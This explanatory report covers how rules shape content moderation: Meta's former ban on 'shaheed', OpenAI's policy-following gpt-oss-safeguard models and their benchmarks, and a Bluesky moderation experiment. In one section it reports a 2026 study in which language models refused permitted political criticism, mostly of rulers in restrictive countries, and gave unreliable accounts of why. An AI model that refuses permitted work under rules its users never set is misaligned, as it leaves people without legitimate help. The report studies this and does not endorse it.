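The 77% figure could be too low. One of Facebook's internal rules was wrong about Arabic, so if the people who checked the posts judged them by those rules, they would have counted some harmless posts as correct removals.

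### The ban on "shaheed"

Meta's guidelines for reviewers treated "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to someone on the list. The company based this on the word's English translation, "martyr". Its public rules gave "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", about the Oklahoma City bomber, as an example of forbidden praise, and the Arabic version used "shaheed" for "martyr".

The usual exceptions for news, condemnation and neutral discussion did not apply. Meta said it would leave up an article that quoted someone else using "shaheed", but would remove one whose author used it. Each removal counted as a severe strike, which brought the user closer to losing their account. In its request for the Board's advice, Meta (2023) estimated, based on the impressions of policy staff and reviewers, that the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. In a separate analysis of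 two months of reviews, removals for the word were the largest single category under the dangerous-organisations policy.

The Oversight Board gave the example of a resident who complains about the state of a local road. The road is named after a man on Meta's list, and its name includes "shaheed", so Meta would remove the complaint. A reviewer fluent in the local dialect would understand that the post was about the road but would still have to delete it. Hiring more Arabic speakers, as the leaked documents recommended, could not have corrected this mistake.

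The Board commissioned linguists and social-media researchers to study how people use the word "shaheed". It also held discussions with participants from three regions and with specialists in automation and counterterrorism. The word is related to bearing witness, and it is also a first name and a surname. People use it for those who die performing a religious duty, serving their country or in a natural disaster, and for victims of terrorism. New Zealand's government told the Board that it had called those killed in Christchurch "shuhada", the plural. Meta knew that reporters in Pakistan used the word for listed men without sharing their violent ideology.

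The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. It delayed publication and had researchers examine more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta's ban would have removed many that applied the word to listed people. Meta, which also had access to the removed posts, told the Board that the crisis had not changed how people used or understood the word.

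There was some evidence for keeping the ban. Meta found three court cases that linked the word to terrorist offences. In one, a man convicted of plotting an attack in Copenhagen had told a relative that he wanted to die as a "shaheed". But Meta had no concrete data connecting the word's use online with violence. A minority of the Board preferred to keep the ban or adopt a more cautious reform. Some stressed that terrorist groups use "shaheed" to glorify killers. Others thought that without good data on either the harm or the mistaken removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, objected that the Board's approach would let prohibited content stay up.

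The majority recommended that Meta remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement that advocates using or carrying one or expresses an intent to do so, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Meta had suggested six signals, including "military language", which the Board considered too broad. The Board also wanted the exceptions for news and discussion to apply even when a signal was present, because news outlets often illustrate a militant's death with a picture of him armed.

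Meta already had much of this linguistic evidence. It had begun reviewing the ban in spring 2020 and consulted 44 outside stakeholders, including linguists, scholars of Islam, counterterrorism experts and journalists. They explained that the meaning varied with the speaker, the context and the person named. Staff developed two alternatives but saw serious drawbacks in both and kept the ban. Almost three years passed before Meta asked the Board.

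The error therefore came from a policy team that employed specialists in dangerous organisations and had asked linguists for advice. The linguists could show that the rule was based on a misreading of the word, but they could not suspend it while the company looked for a better one. The ban was also the easiest option to enforce because, as Meta acknowledged, it did not require anyone to work out what a user meant. It mainly harmed Arabic speakers and other communities that use the word.

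After the Board's opinion in March 2024, Meta tested the three signals on real posts from the markets where the word was common. In July it agreed to end the blanket ban. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* gives the Board's estimate of the effect, a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The estimate measures how much more widely people used or saw the word, but not how many of the additional posts glorified violence.

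Meta refused a request to publish how many entities were in each tier of its list, saying people could misinterpret the totals without the full list, which it also keeps secret. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, called this response completely inadequate. Meta also refused a request to publish its accuracy by language or region. The Board had warned that a system can do well on average across a policy and badly on one word. Meta has since begun measuring different kinds of violation within the policy separately, but it keeps the results private, so outsiders still can't replace the 77% figure with a better one.

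### What models refuse without a rule

Meta had at least written down its ban on "shaheed", so the Oversight Board could examine it and the company could repeal it. Language models also follow norms that their users did not set and may not know about. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies on criticism of the governments of five places that actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

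For each place, the researchers picked four targets, such as the president, a named leader, the ruling party or the government as a whole. They sent every model seven requests about each target, five times each. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia in March 2026, with the cloud providers' additional safety filters switched off, and received 13,524 usable answers. A language model sorted the answers into refusals and compliance using criteria that experts had refined on 1,090 examples. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

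The models refused 34% of requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive places and 14% in the permissive ones. Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups, and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write criticism, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for permissive and restrictive places. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. In one refusal, it said it could not criticise Xi "or any other political leader". The Board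 found no sign of such a general rule and warned that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

Local law doesn't explain the whole pattern of refusals, though some refusals mentioned it. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Taiwan allows criticism of its leaders and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Turkey punishes such criticism, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The models may have learned which subjects people treat as sensitive, and those subjects only partly overlap with what the law forbids.

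The Board could not determine the cause. Training text, later training to shape the models' behaviour, and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. The Board tested only ten places, in one language, and used the underlying models rather than the chatbots most people use.

Another weakness of the flyer request is that it placed the protest in the country concerned, so a model might reasonably have taken into account that the user could go to prison for handing out the flyer. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. The request did not describe someone like the Board's own example of the harm, a demonstrator in Brisbane protesting about China, who would face much less danger. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer request.

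The only standing instruction in the test told the models to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly, so a model that acted on even a well-meant concern for safety would be applying a rule the user did not choose. Similarly, a developer who gives a model only the category "political extremism" leaves it to decide whether a leaflet against the Thai king belongs there. The Board measured what models would write, and they may behave differently when they label other people's posts. A developer could check by giving a model versions of the same leaflet that name different rulers and comparing the labels.

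## A written policy as the classifier: gpt-oss-safeguard

A written definition with exceptions and examples leaves a model less to decide than a category name alone. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models built to apply such definitions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them, modify them and run them on their own hardware.

### What goes in and what comes out

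The model receives a policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision along with its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company prepared with ROOST, a developer of open-source safety tools, recommends a policy with four parts, in this order: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short examples of borderline cases. The model works through the policy in writing, then answers in the format the developer has chosen. The answer can be just a 1 or 0, or it can include the numbers of the broken rules, a confidence level and a short rationale. The developer then decides what happens to the content.

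OpenAI advises developers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, work best. A platform with a rulebook as long as Facebook's would have to compress it or split it up, and OpenAI found that putting several policies in one prompt made the model slightly less accurate. Somebody therefore has to choose which exceptions to drop, which takes knowledge of the harm. The choice can matter a good deal, since Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that detailed rules raised models' F1 scores by up to 25%.

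### From GPT-4 to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI described an earlier version of the method, which relied heavily on policy experts, in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023). The experts label a small number of examples according to a written policy, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the policy text without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, find the ambiguity in the policy that caused the difference and rewrite that passage. GPT-4 then labels the examples again, and the process repeats until the experts are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. A disagreement could reveal a fault in the policy as well as in the model, but only because experts had already decided the right answers.

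OpenAI later built an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it was trained on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded for matching correct judgments by human experts. The open models use the same approach. Their users therefore benefit from experts who helped teach the model to apply policies, but those experts have never seen a new user's policy. The user guide suggests running a draft policy through the model to find overly broad definitions and borderline cases. This resembles the 2023 procedure, but without the experts' labels.

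### How accurately it follows a policy

The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a model several policies and one text. The model scores a point only if its labels match the reference labels under every policy, a measure OpenAI calls multi-policy accuracy. OpenAI also measured F1 on two public datasets, one it released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to an open-source chatbot.

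| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Because a model must get every policy right at once, the 46.3% score understates its accuracy on individual policies. If a model judged k policies independently and got each one right with probability a, it would get all of them right with probability a^k. A score of 46.3% would then correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five, or about 93% if there were ten. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. Even 93% might not be impressive, because if most texts broke few of the policies, a model could come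 close to it by rarely flagging anything.

The special training clearly helped, since the larger model scored nearly 14 points higher than plain gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model beat gpt-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's main general models, by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI gives no margin of error for this test. The company tested 14 languages, but with translated exam questions, so the results don't show how well the model would apply a policy to posts in Arabic or Bengali.

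OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. Collecting those examples is the expert work that a written policy lets a developer skip. The model is also too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content. Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select, so improving the policy doesn't help with content they miss.

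An outside test found that gpt-oss-safeguard does much worse when a policy's rules affect one another. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with its own policies, and asked which rules the conversation broke. When the rules were independent, with about 16 per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases. When the team added exceptions and conditions that could reverse another rule's result, the figure fell to 2.0%. GPT-5.5, a general model, fell only from 54.0% to 35.3%. When the team rewrote the rules around invented concepts, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 0.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 12.9%.

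The drop at the second stage is worrying because experts contribute much of their knowledge as exceptions, such as those for medical photographs or news reports about a militant. But gpt-oss-safeguard-120b recovered to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy. The model mostly struggled to combine rules, and a developer can reduce that problem by breaking a policy into separate questions, though this costs more to run.

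Language models also produced the benchmark's policies and reference labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the sample they reviewed, but even a few wrong labels can greatly lower exact-match scores. If one label in 20 were wrong, a perfect model would match all 16 labels in only about 44% of cases. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

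### An undefined word in a forum's rules

OpenAI's own example of a possible user is a video-game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Suppose the forum for an online racing game gives the model this policy:

> **Instructions.** Answer 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Name the rule and explain briefly.
>
> **Violates (C1).** Posts that help players cheat.
>
> **Safe (C0).** Posts that report cheaters or discuss how to stop them.

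The model might well answer as follows.

| Post | Model's answer | What the forum's moderators want |
|---|---|---|
| "This program makes your car faster in online races. Link below." | 1, C1: offers cheating software | Remove |
| "Someone in last night's race was using a speed hack. Here's the clip." | 0, C0: reports a cheater | Keep |
| "Reverse into the barrier at the third bend and you skip half the lap." | 1, C1: exploits a bug for an unfair advantage | Keep |
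| "My hand cramps, so I set up an app that holds the accelerator down." | 1, C1: automates the player's input | Keep |

The third post describes a trick that many players enjoy and that the moderators have always allowed. The policy doesn't mention bugs or unfair advantages. The model applied it using a common meaning of "cheat". The explanation reads as if it came from the policy, so an owner who didn't know the game might see nothing wrong.

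The moderators could add a definition: "Cheating means using software that is not part of the game to gain an advantage in an online race." This clears the post about the barrier but probably still catches the player with the cramped hand, unless someone who knows how disabled people play games thinks to add an exception. The 2023 procedure would reveal the problem only if the experts had included such a post among their examples.

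Willner saw the same thing happen with more serious material. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), he and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had run Facebook's civic integrity team, reported on models that were given a hate-speech policy with no list of protected groups. The models often overlooked groups based on gender, for example, or extended protection to groups the policy was not meant to cover, such as hobbyists. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) warns social scientists that language models can "fail silently" in this way, because they produce plausible labels even for a category that nobody has properly defined.

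A definition helps only if the model follows it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of categories in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, for instance by attaching one kind of protest's definition to another's name. On news reports of US protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the swapped definitions in about 11% of cases and kept to the original categories in 56%. By contrast, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that models generally put an explicit definition ahead of what they had learned.

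The swap is an artificial test, and a model trained to follow policies should do better than Mistral-7B. Still, it suggests a simple precaution for anyone who uses a familiar word in an unusual sense. The forum could call its category "outside software", which has fewer unwanted associations than "cheating".

### Writing for a model

Willner and Chakrabarti give advice on a policy's format and order as well as its definitions. They recommend Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type that is common in the text models learn from. They compare the sections of a policy to a series of sieves, because a model tends to put a post in the first category that fits. The most common category should usually come first, which often means starting with what the platform allows. A category that matters more, such as child abuse material, should come before a broader one that would also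 fit, such as sexual content. Within each category, they put exclusions before inclusions. Their sample hate-speech policy lists traits it does not protect, including political party, profession and hobby.

They admitted that the resulting documents can be hard to maintain and so repetitive that people struggle to read them. This is a problem if the policy needs to be checked by a lawyer or regional specialist, who may find an ordinary document easier to review and may miss an error introduced in the conversion.

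Small changes in how a policy is presented can also alter decisions. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 requests for music playlists, which moderators had already labelled, using several versions of a policy with nearly the same meaning. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some requests. A platform that compared only the averages would not notice that the system now blocked some requests it had previously accepted.

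The order of the rules can matter even more. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) found that clearer definitions and examples made four open models considerably better at classifying political events. But reversing the order of the entries, while keeping the definitions the same, changed 21.2% of the labels on a set of 312 texts.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues later used this sensitivity to find unclear passages in policies. For *CoPE* (2025), they wrote a policy, had a language model rephrase it without changing the meaning, and used a GPT-4-based system to label the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people decided which was more faithful to the original policy, and the team rewrote the unclear passages. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 90%. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model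 on policies revised this way, with strict and lenient versions that gave the same post opposite labels. Because the right label depended on the policy, the model could not do well in training by learning what usually counts as hateful. On the team's own hate-speech test, it reached an F1 score of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o.

The procedure is a good way to find ambiguity, but not to find assumptions that both versions share. The team set aside every post on which the two versions agreed. If the racing forum rephrased "help players cheat" as "assist users in cheating", the model would probably flag the barrier trick both times, and nobody would review it. The team also avoided rules that depended on an author's intentions or on whether a claim was true, because the text alone could not settle those questions. Telling propaganda from evidence in videos of the Syrian war often depends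 on them.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

If the forum deletes the post about the barrier, several people may have contributed to the error. The owner left a word undefined, an engineer may have shortened the policy, and OpenAI trained the model that interpreted the word. Palla and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy's wording, the model's reading of it, or an interaction between the two. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the reference label may also be wrong, so even a clear disagreement in a test doesn't show what caused the error.

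Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. They acknowledge that recording every edit would be burdensome, but their own experiment shows why the log might have to include changes to punctuation.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a model cannot take responsibility for its decisions, so it should do no more than assist people who can. They also point out that a platform's policy is often only one of several sets of instructions given to the model, and that the model developer's instructions take priority. This is less of a problem with gpt-oss-safeguard, because whoever runs it controls all the instructions, though not what it learned in training.

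They worry more about what happens to a community when its volunteers stop applying its rules. Moderators who argue over a racing trick learn how the game is changing and may revise the rule. If the model decides every case, they lose much of that knowledge, and the policy becomes harder to keep up to date. Requiring a person to approve every decision would be impractical on a large platform, which already relies on conventional classifiers. A named policy owner and a working appeals process would address part of the objection with much less work.

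### The case for policy-as-prompt

Human moderators fill gaps in a policy with their own assumptions too, as Facebook discovered when reviewers in India took "sexually explicit" to include kissing. In a talk transcribed in Iyer's *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (2024), Willner said that moderators don't really consult the rules. They read them, form a rough idea of the meaning, and work from that until their boss objects. After a thousand decisions, they usually can't recall why they made any particular one. It is therefore usually unfair to compare the model with an attentive specialist who has plenty of time, because no such person would have seen the post. GPT-4 was often not far behind even the well-trained moderators in OpenAI's 2023 comparison, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*.

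Speed also lets experts test and revise their rules. Willner compared traditional policy writing to astrology because writers had to guess how moderators would react to their wording, and retraining took too long for proper experiments. With a model, a specialist can try two definitions on the same thousand posts and compare the results that afternoon. If a new slang term appears or a court changes the law, the platform can update its rule within hours. Separate rules for different countries also become more practical, which could avoid some of the errors of a single global rulebook.

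Small platforms may gain the most, because few can afford a large moderation staff or tens of thousands of labelled examples. Willner thinks the burden of moderation is an underrated reason why social media became so centralised. Chakrabarti and colleagues' model runs on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. A small platform can also borrow a policy from someone who knows more about the subject. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* with a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover topics such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and draw on research into teenagers' development. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) noted that outside organisations had contributed and that OpenAI described the policies as a starting point, not a complete definition of teen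 safety. The policies also work with other companies' models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*.

Willner's moral argument is harder to answer than the practical ones. Moderation exposes people to traumatic material, and he compared improving moderators' working conditions to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job. He also objected to the usual demand for more cultural context in moderation, because it often means recruiting members of persecuted groups to read abuse aimed at them. A written policy partly avoids this problem, because a few members of these groups could help draft and test it without having to read hateful posts all day, although somebody still has to look at the difficult cases.

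### What a written explanation can show

A conventional classifier may output only a 95% probability that a post breaks a rule, which gives the author nothing to dispute. Willner calls a model's explanation a "reason-shaped" answer and does not claim that it reveals true reasoning. He values it because he can change the policy in response and see whether the decision changes. A model's explanation once persuaded him that his own decision had been wrong.

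These explanations are less useful for judging the policy itself. Under Meta's former ban on "shaheed", a model reviewing the resident's complaint about a road could correctly identify the listed man in the road's name, cite the rule and recommend removal. Every step would follow from the policy, but the decision would still be absurd. Reading such explanations would not have revealed what the linguists knew about the word.

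The explanation may not reflect the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include made-up content and language that departs from the policy it was given. According to *LPG* (2026), models that reason freely tend to skim a policy and rely instead on ideas of safety from their training.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably show whether it was given the right definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave models definitions from the wrong dataset, such as a definition of hate speech for a task about toxic behaviour in games. The labels shifted towards the wrong definition, but the models' stated confidence did not fall. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at noticing a mismatch. Even the right definition, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of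 the errors that models made when given only the task's name.

A second model can check explanations for some of these faults. In *AdaGuard* (2026), one model writes explanations as training data, and another searches them for outside criteria, assumptions or the first model's "own default policies". This check could have caught the phrase "unfair advantage" in the racing forum's explanation and alerted the owner to the missing definition. It would probably have passed the explanation for removing the complaint about the road, because that explanation relied only on Meta's rule.

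## How much policy a model needs: an experiment on Bluesky posts

The exceptions experts write make a policy long. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues tested how much of that length a model needs. They used posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its users' posts along with the labels its moderators and software attach to them. This lets outsiders compare a model with the platform's actual moderation system.

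### Four sets of posts

The team's dataset, *ModerationBench*, contains about 4,000 posts from March to December 2025, in four subsets of about 1,000 each.

| Subset | How the team chose the posts | Harmful, in the team's view | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn at random from all public posts | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Posts with a Bluesky label, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
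| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | Posts by verified news outlets, universities, governments and similar bodies | 0% | 0% |

The nine labels cover porn, sexual content, sexual cartoons, nudity, graphic media, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats. Software applies most of the labels for images, and human moderators apply the last three. A labelled post normally stays on Bluesky. A companion audit, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), explains that the app hides the post, covers it with a warning or just shows a badge, depending on the label and the user's settings. Bluesky allows labelled adult content, so many of the "harmful" posts in the study only needed a label.

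Two authors judged every post separately, using Bluesky's definitions and a codebook they wrote after a trial on 100 posts. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.813), and a third author decided the cases they could not settle. The researchers then tested ten open-weight models, two commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two specialised safety classifiers, all of which can process both images and text.

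### What, why and how

The study divides a policy into three parts. The labels define what to look for, in about a sentence each. The rationale explains why, by giving general principles, such as respect for others, and the kinds of speech the platform wants to protect. The details explain how to decide, by listing what each label includes and excludes. For instance, Bluesky's definition of rudeness covers crude language "without constructive purpose", and the details add that swearing at a situation or an object doesn't count.

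| Platform | Labels (what) | Rationale (why) | Details (how) | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 242 | 1,574 | 1,198 | 3,014 |
| Meta | 1,854 | 3,156 | 21,288 | 26,298 |

Details make up 40% of Bluesky's policy and 81% of Meta's.

With only the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators. Adding the details roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale helped less, and some models flagged slightly more when given it in addition to the details. Exceptions probably account for much of the improvement, since a one-sentence definition of rudeness fits a lot of ordinary swearing.

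Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the two best open-weight models, made the same flagging decision at every level of detail on 95% and 96% of the random posts, respectively. But when fewer than 3% of posts are harmful, changing the decision on 1% or 2% of all posts can greatly alter a model's precision.

Bluesky's full policy is at least six times as long as the 300 to 450 words that worked best in OpenAI's early tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, but it still helped the general models. The team did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, and the two safety classifiers it did test performed badly on random posts. Llama Guard 4, trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, a general model from the same family, scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a small model trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of random posts. The team had used it to check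 each post against ten categories separately and counted the post as flagged if any answer passed the threshold, so each post had ten chances to be flagged wrongly.

### What an F1 score of 0.60 means

Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on the random posts. With the full policy, it had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 score of 0.60. Bluesky's own system had an F1 score of 0.22. In 1,000 random posts, 27 of them harmful, a model with Gemini's scores would catch about 18 harmful posts, miss 9 and wrongly flag about 15 harmless ones.

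Fifteen false alarms per thousand posts would be a lot across a whole platform. Bluesky (2026) counted 1.41 billion new posts in 2025, or nearly 3.9 million a day, so the model would wrongly flag about 58,000 posts a day. If people checked every flag, right or wrong, they would review about 127,000 posts a day. That year, human moderators reviewed the roughly 27,000 reports that Bluesky's users sent each day. A platform might accept unchecked mistakes when the result is a warning label, but it is unlikely to accept them when the result is a suspension.

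The comparison with Bluesky's system makes the model's advantage look larger than it was. The published scores are consistent with a slightly smaller set containing 24 harmful posts, of which Gemini caught 16 and Bluesky 3. The set was probably smaller because the team did not evaluate video. In the full sample, Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27 harmful posts and no harmless ones. That gives Bluesky an F1 score of 0.36, which makes Gemini's score less than twice as high, rather than nearly three times.

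Much of the remaining lead over Bluesky comes from reading every post. All six of Bluesky's correct labels came from its software. Its human moderators mostly see what users report, and they labelled none of the harmful posts in the sample. A rude reply that nobody reported counts as a miss for Bluesky, even if its moderators would have labelled it immediately if they had seen it.

The sample also has only 24 harmful posts, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 47% to 82%, and one more correct answer would raise it by four points. Gemini was the best of a dozen models on these posts, so its score may be partly luck.

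### Rules against examples

A platform can also show a model how its moderators decided earlier cases. Majumdar and colleagues gave models the short label definitions, along with ten past posts for each label and ten harmless ones. The method worked best when the examples were the most typical posts for each label. The counts below for the random posts are the whole numbers that fit the published scores.

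| Model | Caught with full policy (of 24) | False alarms | Caught with typical examples (of 24) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 22 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 21 | 56 |

Gemini's F1 score barely changed, at 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with rules. GPT-5.6 Terra's was also nearly the same, but with examples it caught about 50% more harmful posts and raised almost twice as many false alarms. A platform that cares more about missed threats than about mislabelled jokes might prefer the examples.

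Examples are expensive, however, because the model has to process dozens of extra posts and their images for each decision. Labelling the whole benchmark with Gemini cost $41 with the full policy and $113 with typical examples. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the cost rose from $63 to $2,001. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images a minute with the policy and about 10 with examples.

Models did worst when the examples were the past posts most similar to the one under review, even though a close precedent is normally more useful than a distant one. With these examples, the ten models wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless random posts, compared with 13.6% with typical examples. Most of the extra errors were posts mislabelled as rude. The choice of harmless examples may have contributed, because they came from the official accounts of organisations such as newspapers and universities. An ordinary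 user's banter probably looked more like the rude examples than the harmless ones.

The scoring also put examples at a disadvantage. Bluesky's moderators and software had labelled the examples, but the authors decided the right answers. A model that learned Bluesky's practice from the examples would lose points wherever the authors disagreed with it. In the companion audit, the annotators upheld only 51% of the "rude" labels they checked.

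Examples did better in a follow-up where the same people had labelled both the examples and the test posts. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of written text. They replaced the images in ModerationBench with written descriptions and gave Jev the five posts most similar to each test post, with the authors' labels. Its F1 score on the combined subsets rose from 73% to 79%. Some of these similar posts may have revealed the correct label, because about a quarter of the benchmark consists of posts from organisations' accounts, all of which are harmless.

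Their other tests are more informative, because Jev had the full written rules both times. On sentences covered by Facebook's hate-speech policy, it chose exactly the right rule, or correctly chose none, in 29% of cases without precedents and 52% with five. On comments from six large Reddit communities, the share rose from 53% to 65%. With precedents, a second model, Laya, did better on the Facebook test but slightly worse on the Reddit one. Majumdar and colleagues never combined examples with the full policy, because the prompts would have been too long, so their experiment can't show whether the two work better together on Bluesky.

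### The rules that models cited

After each decision on the moderated posts, the team asked the model for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. Gemma 4 never cited 50% of the policy's 177 rules, Qwen 3.5 never cited 48%, and 40% were never cited by either model.

Many rules had nothing to apply to, because every post in this subset had one of the nine labels, while the guidelines also cover spam, copyright and users who evade bans. The models also chose their quotations after deciding, so the quotations don't show which rules affected the decision. For both reasons, the results don't show that Bluesky could delete half its policy.

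Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the same rules when they gave a post the same label. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 for these posts and 0.58 for posts they labeled differently. For example, Gemma 4 labeled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, citing the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe, citing the protection for provocative political opinions.

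Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that has labeled a post a threat will naturally quote the rule about threats. The quotations are still useful to a policy writer because they show which rules conflict and need an order of priority.

Two authors also judged which model had made the better decision in such cases, and their kappa was only 0.27. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other had called it safe, the two authors agreed on the better decision 40% of the time.

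### Whose reading of the policy

The authors' kappa of 0.813 is an average over easy and hard posts, including 1,000 posts from organisations, on which they agreed completely. Most of their disagreements involved rudeness, intolerance and threats. They acknowledge that they judged replies without seeing the rest of the conversation and that no expert moderators labelled the posts. Bluesky's moderators also lack much of the context. In *Moderating With Humans, For Humans*, Aaron Rodericks of Bluesky wrote that a reviewer who sees a reply telling someone to kill themselves doesn't consider whether the recipient knows it is a joke.

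Experts might have disagreed on the hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a domain expert relabelled 120 items from a study of hate speech on TikTok. The expert agreed with the crowd's label on 96% of the items where the crowd was unanimous and 72% of those where it was split.

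An expert can still contribute distinctions that a majority vote can't. The TikTok expert applied the label "anti-immigrant" only to posts that denigrated migrants as a group, not to calls for stricter immigration policy. A policy writer could state that distinction in one sentence.

Majumdar and colleagues could not test rules of this kind written by Bluesky's own staff, because the platform's instructions to its moderators are not public. Bluesky has an internal framework that links 16 policies to 39 reasons for reporting a post, and it sends reports to moderators specialising in areas such as fraud or harassment. The researchers had to reconstruct the details of the instructions. For the image labels, they had Claude Sonnet turn documentation from Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses, into policy points. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, they used phrases from Bluesky's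 transparency report.

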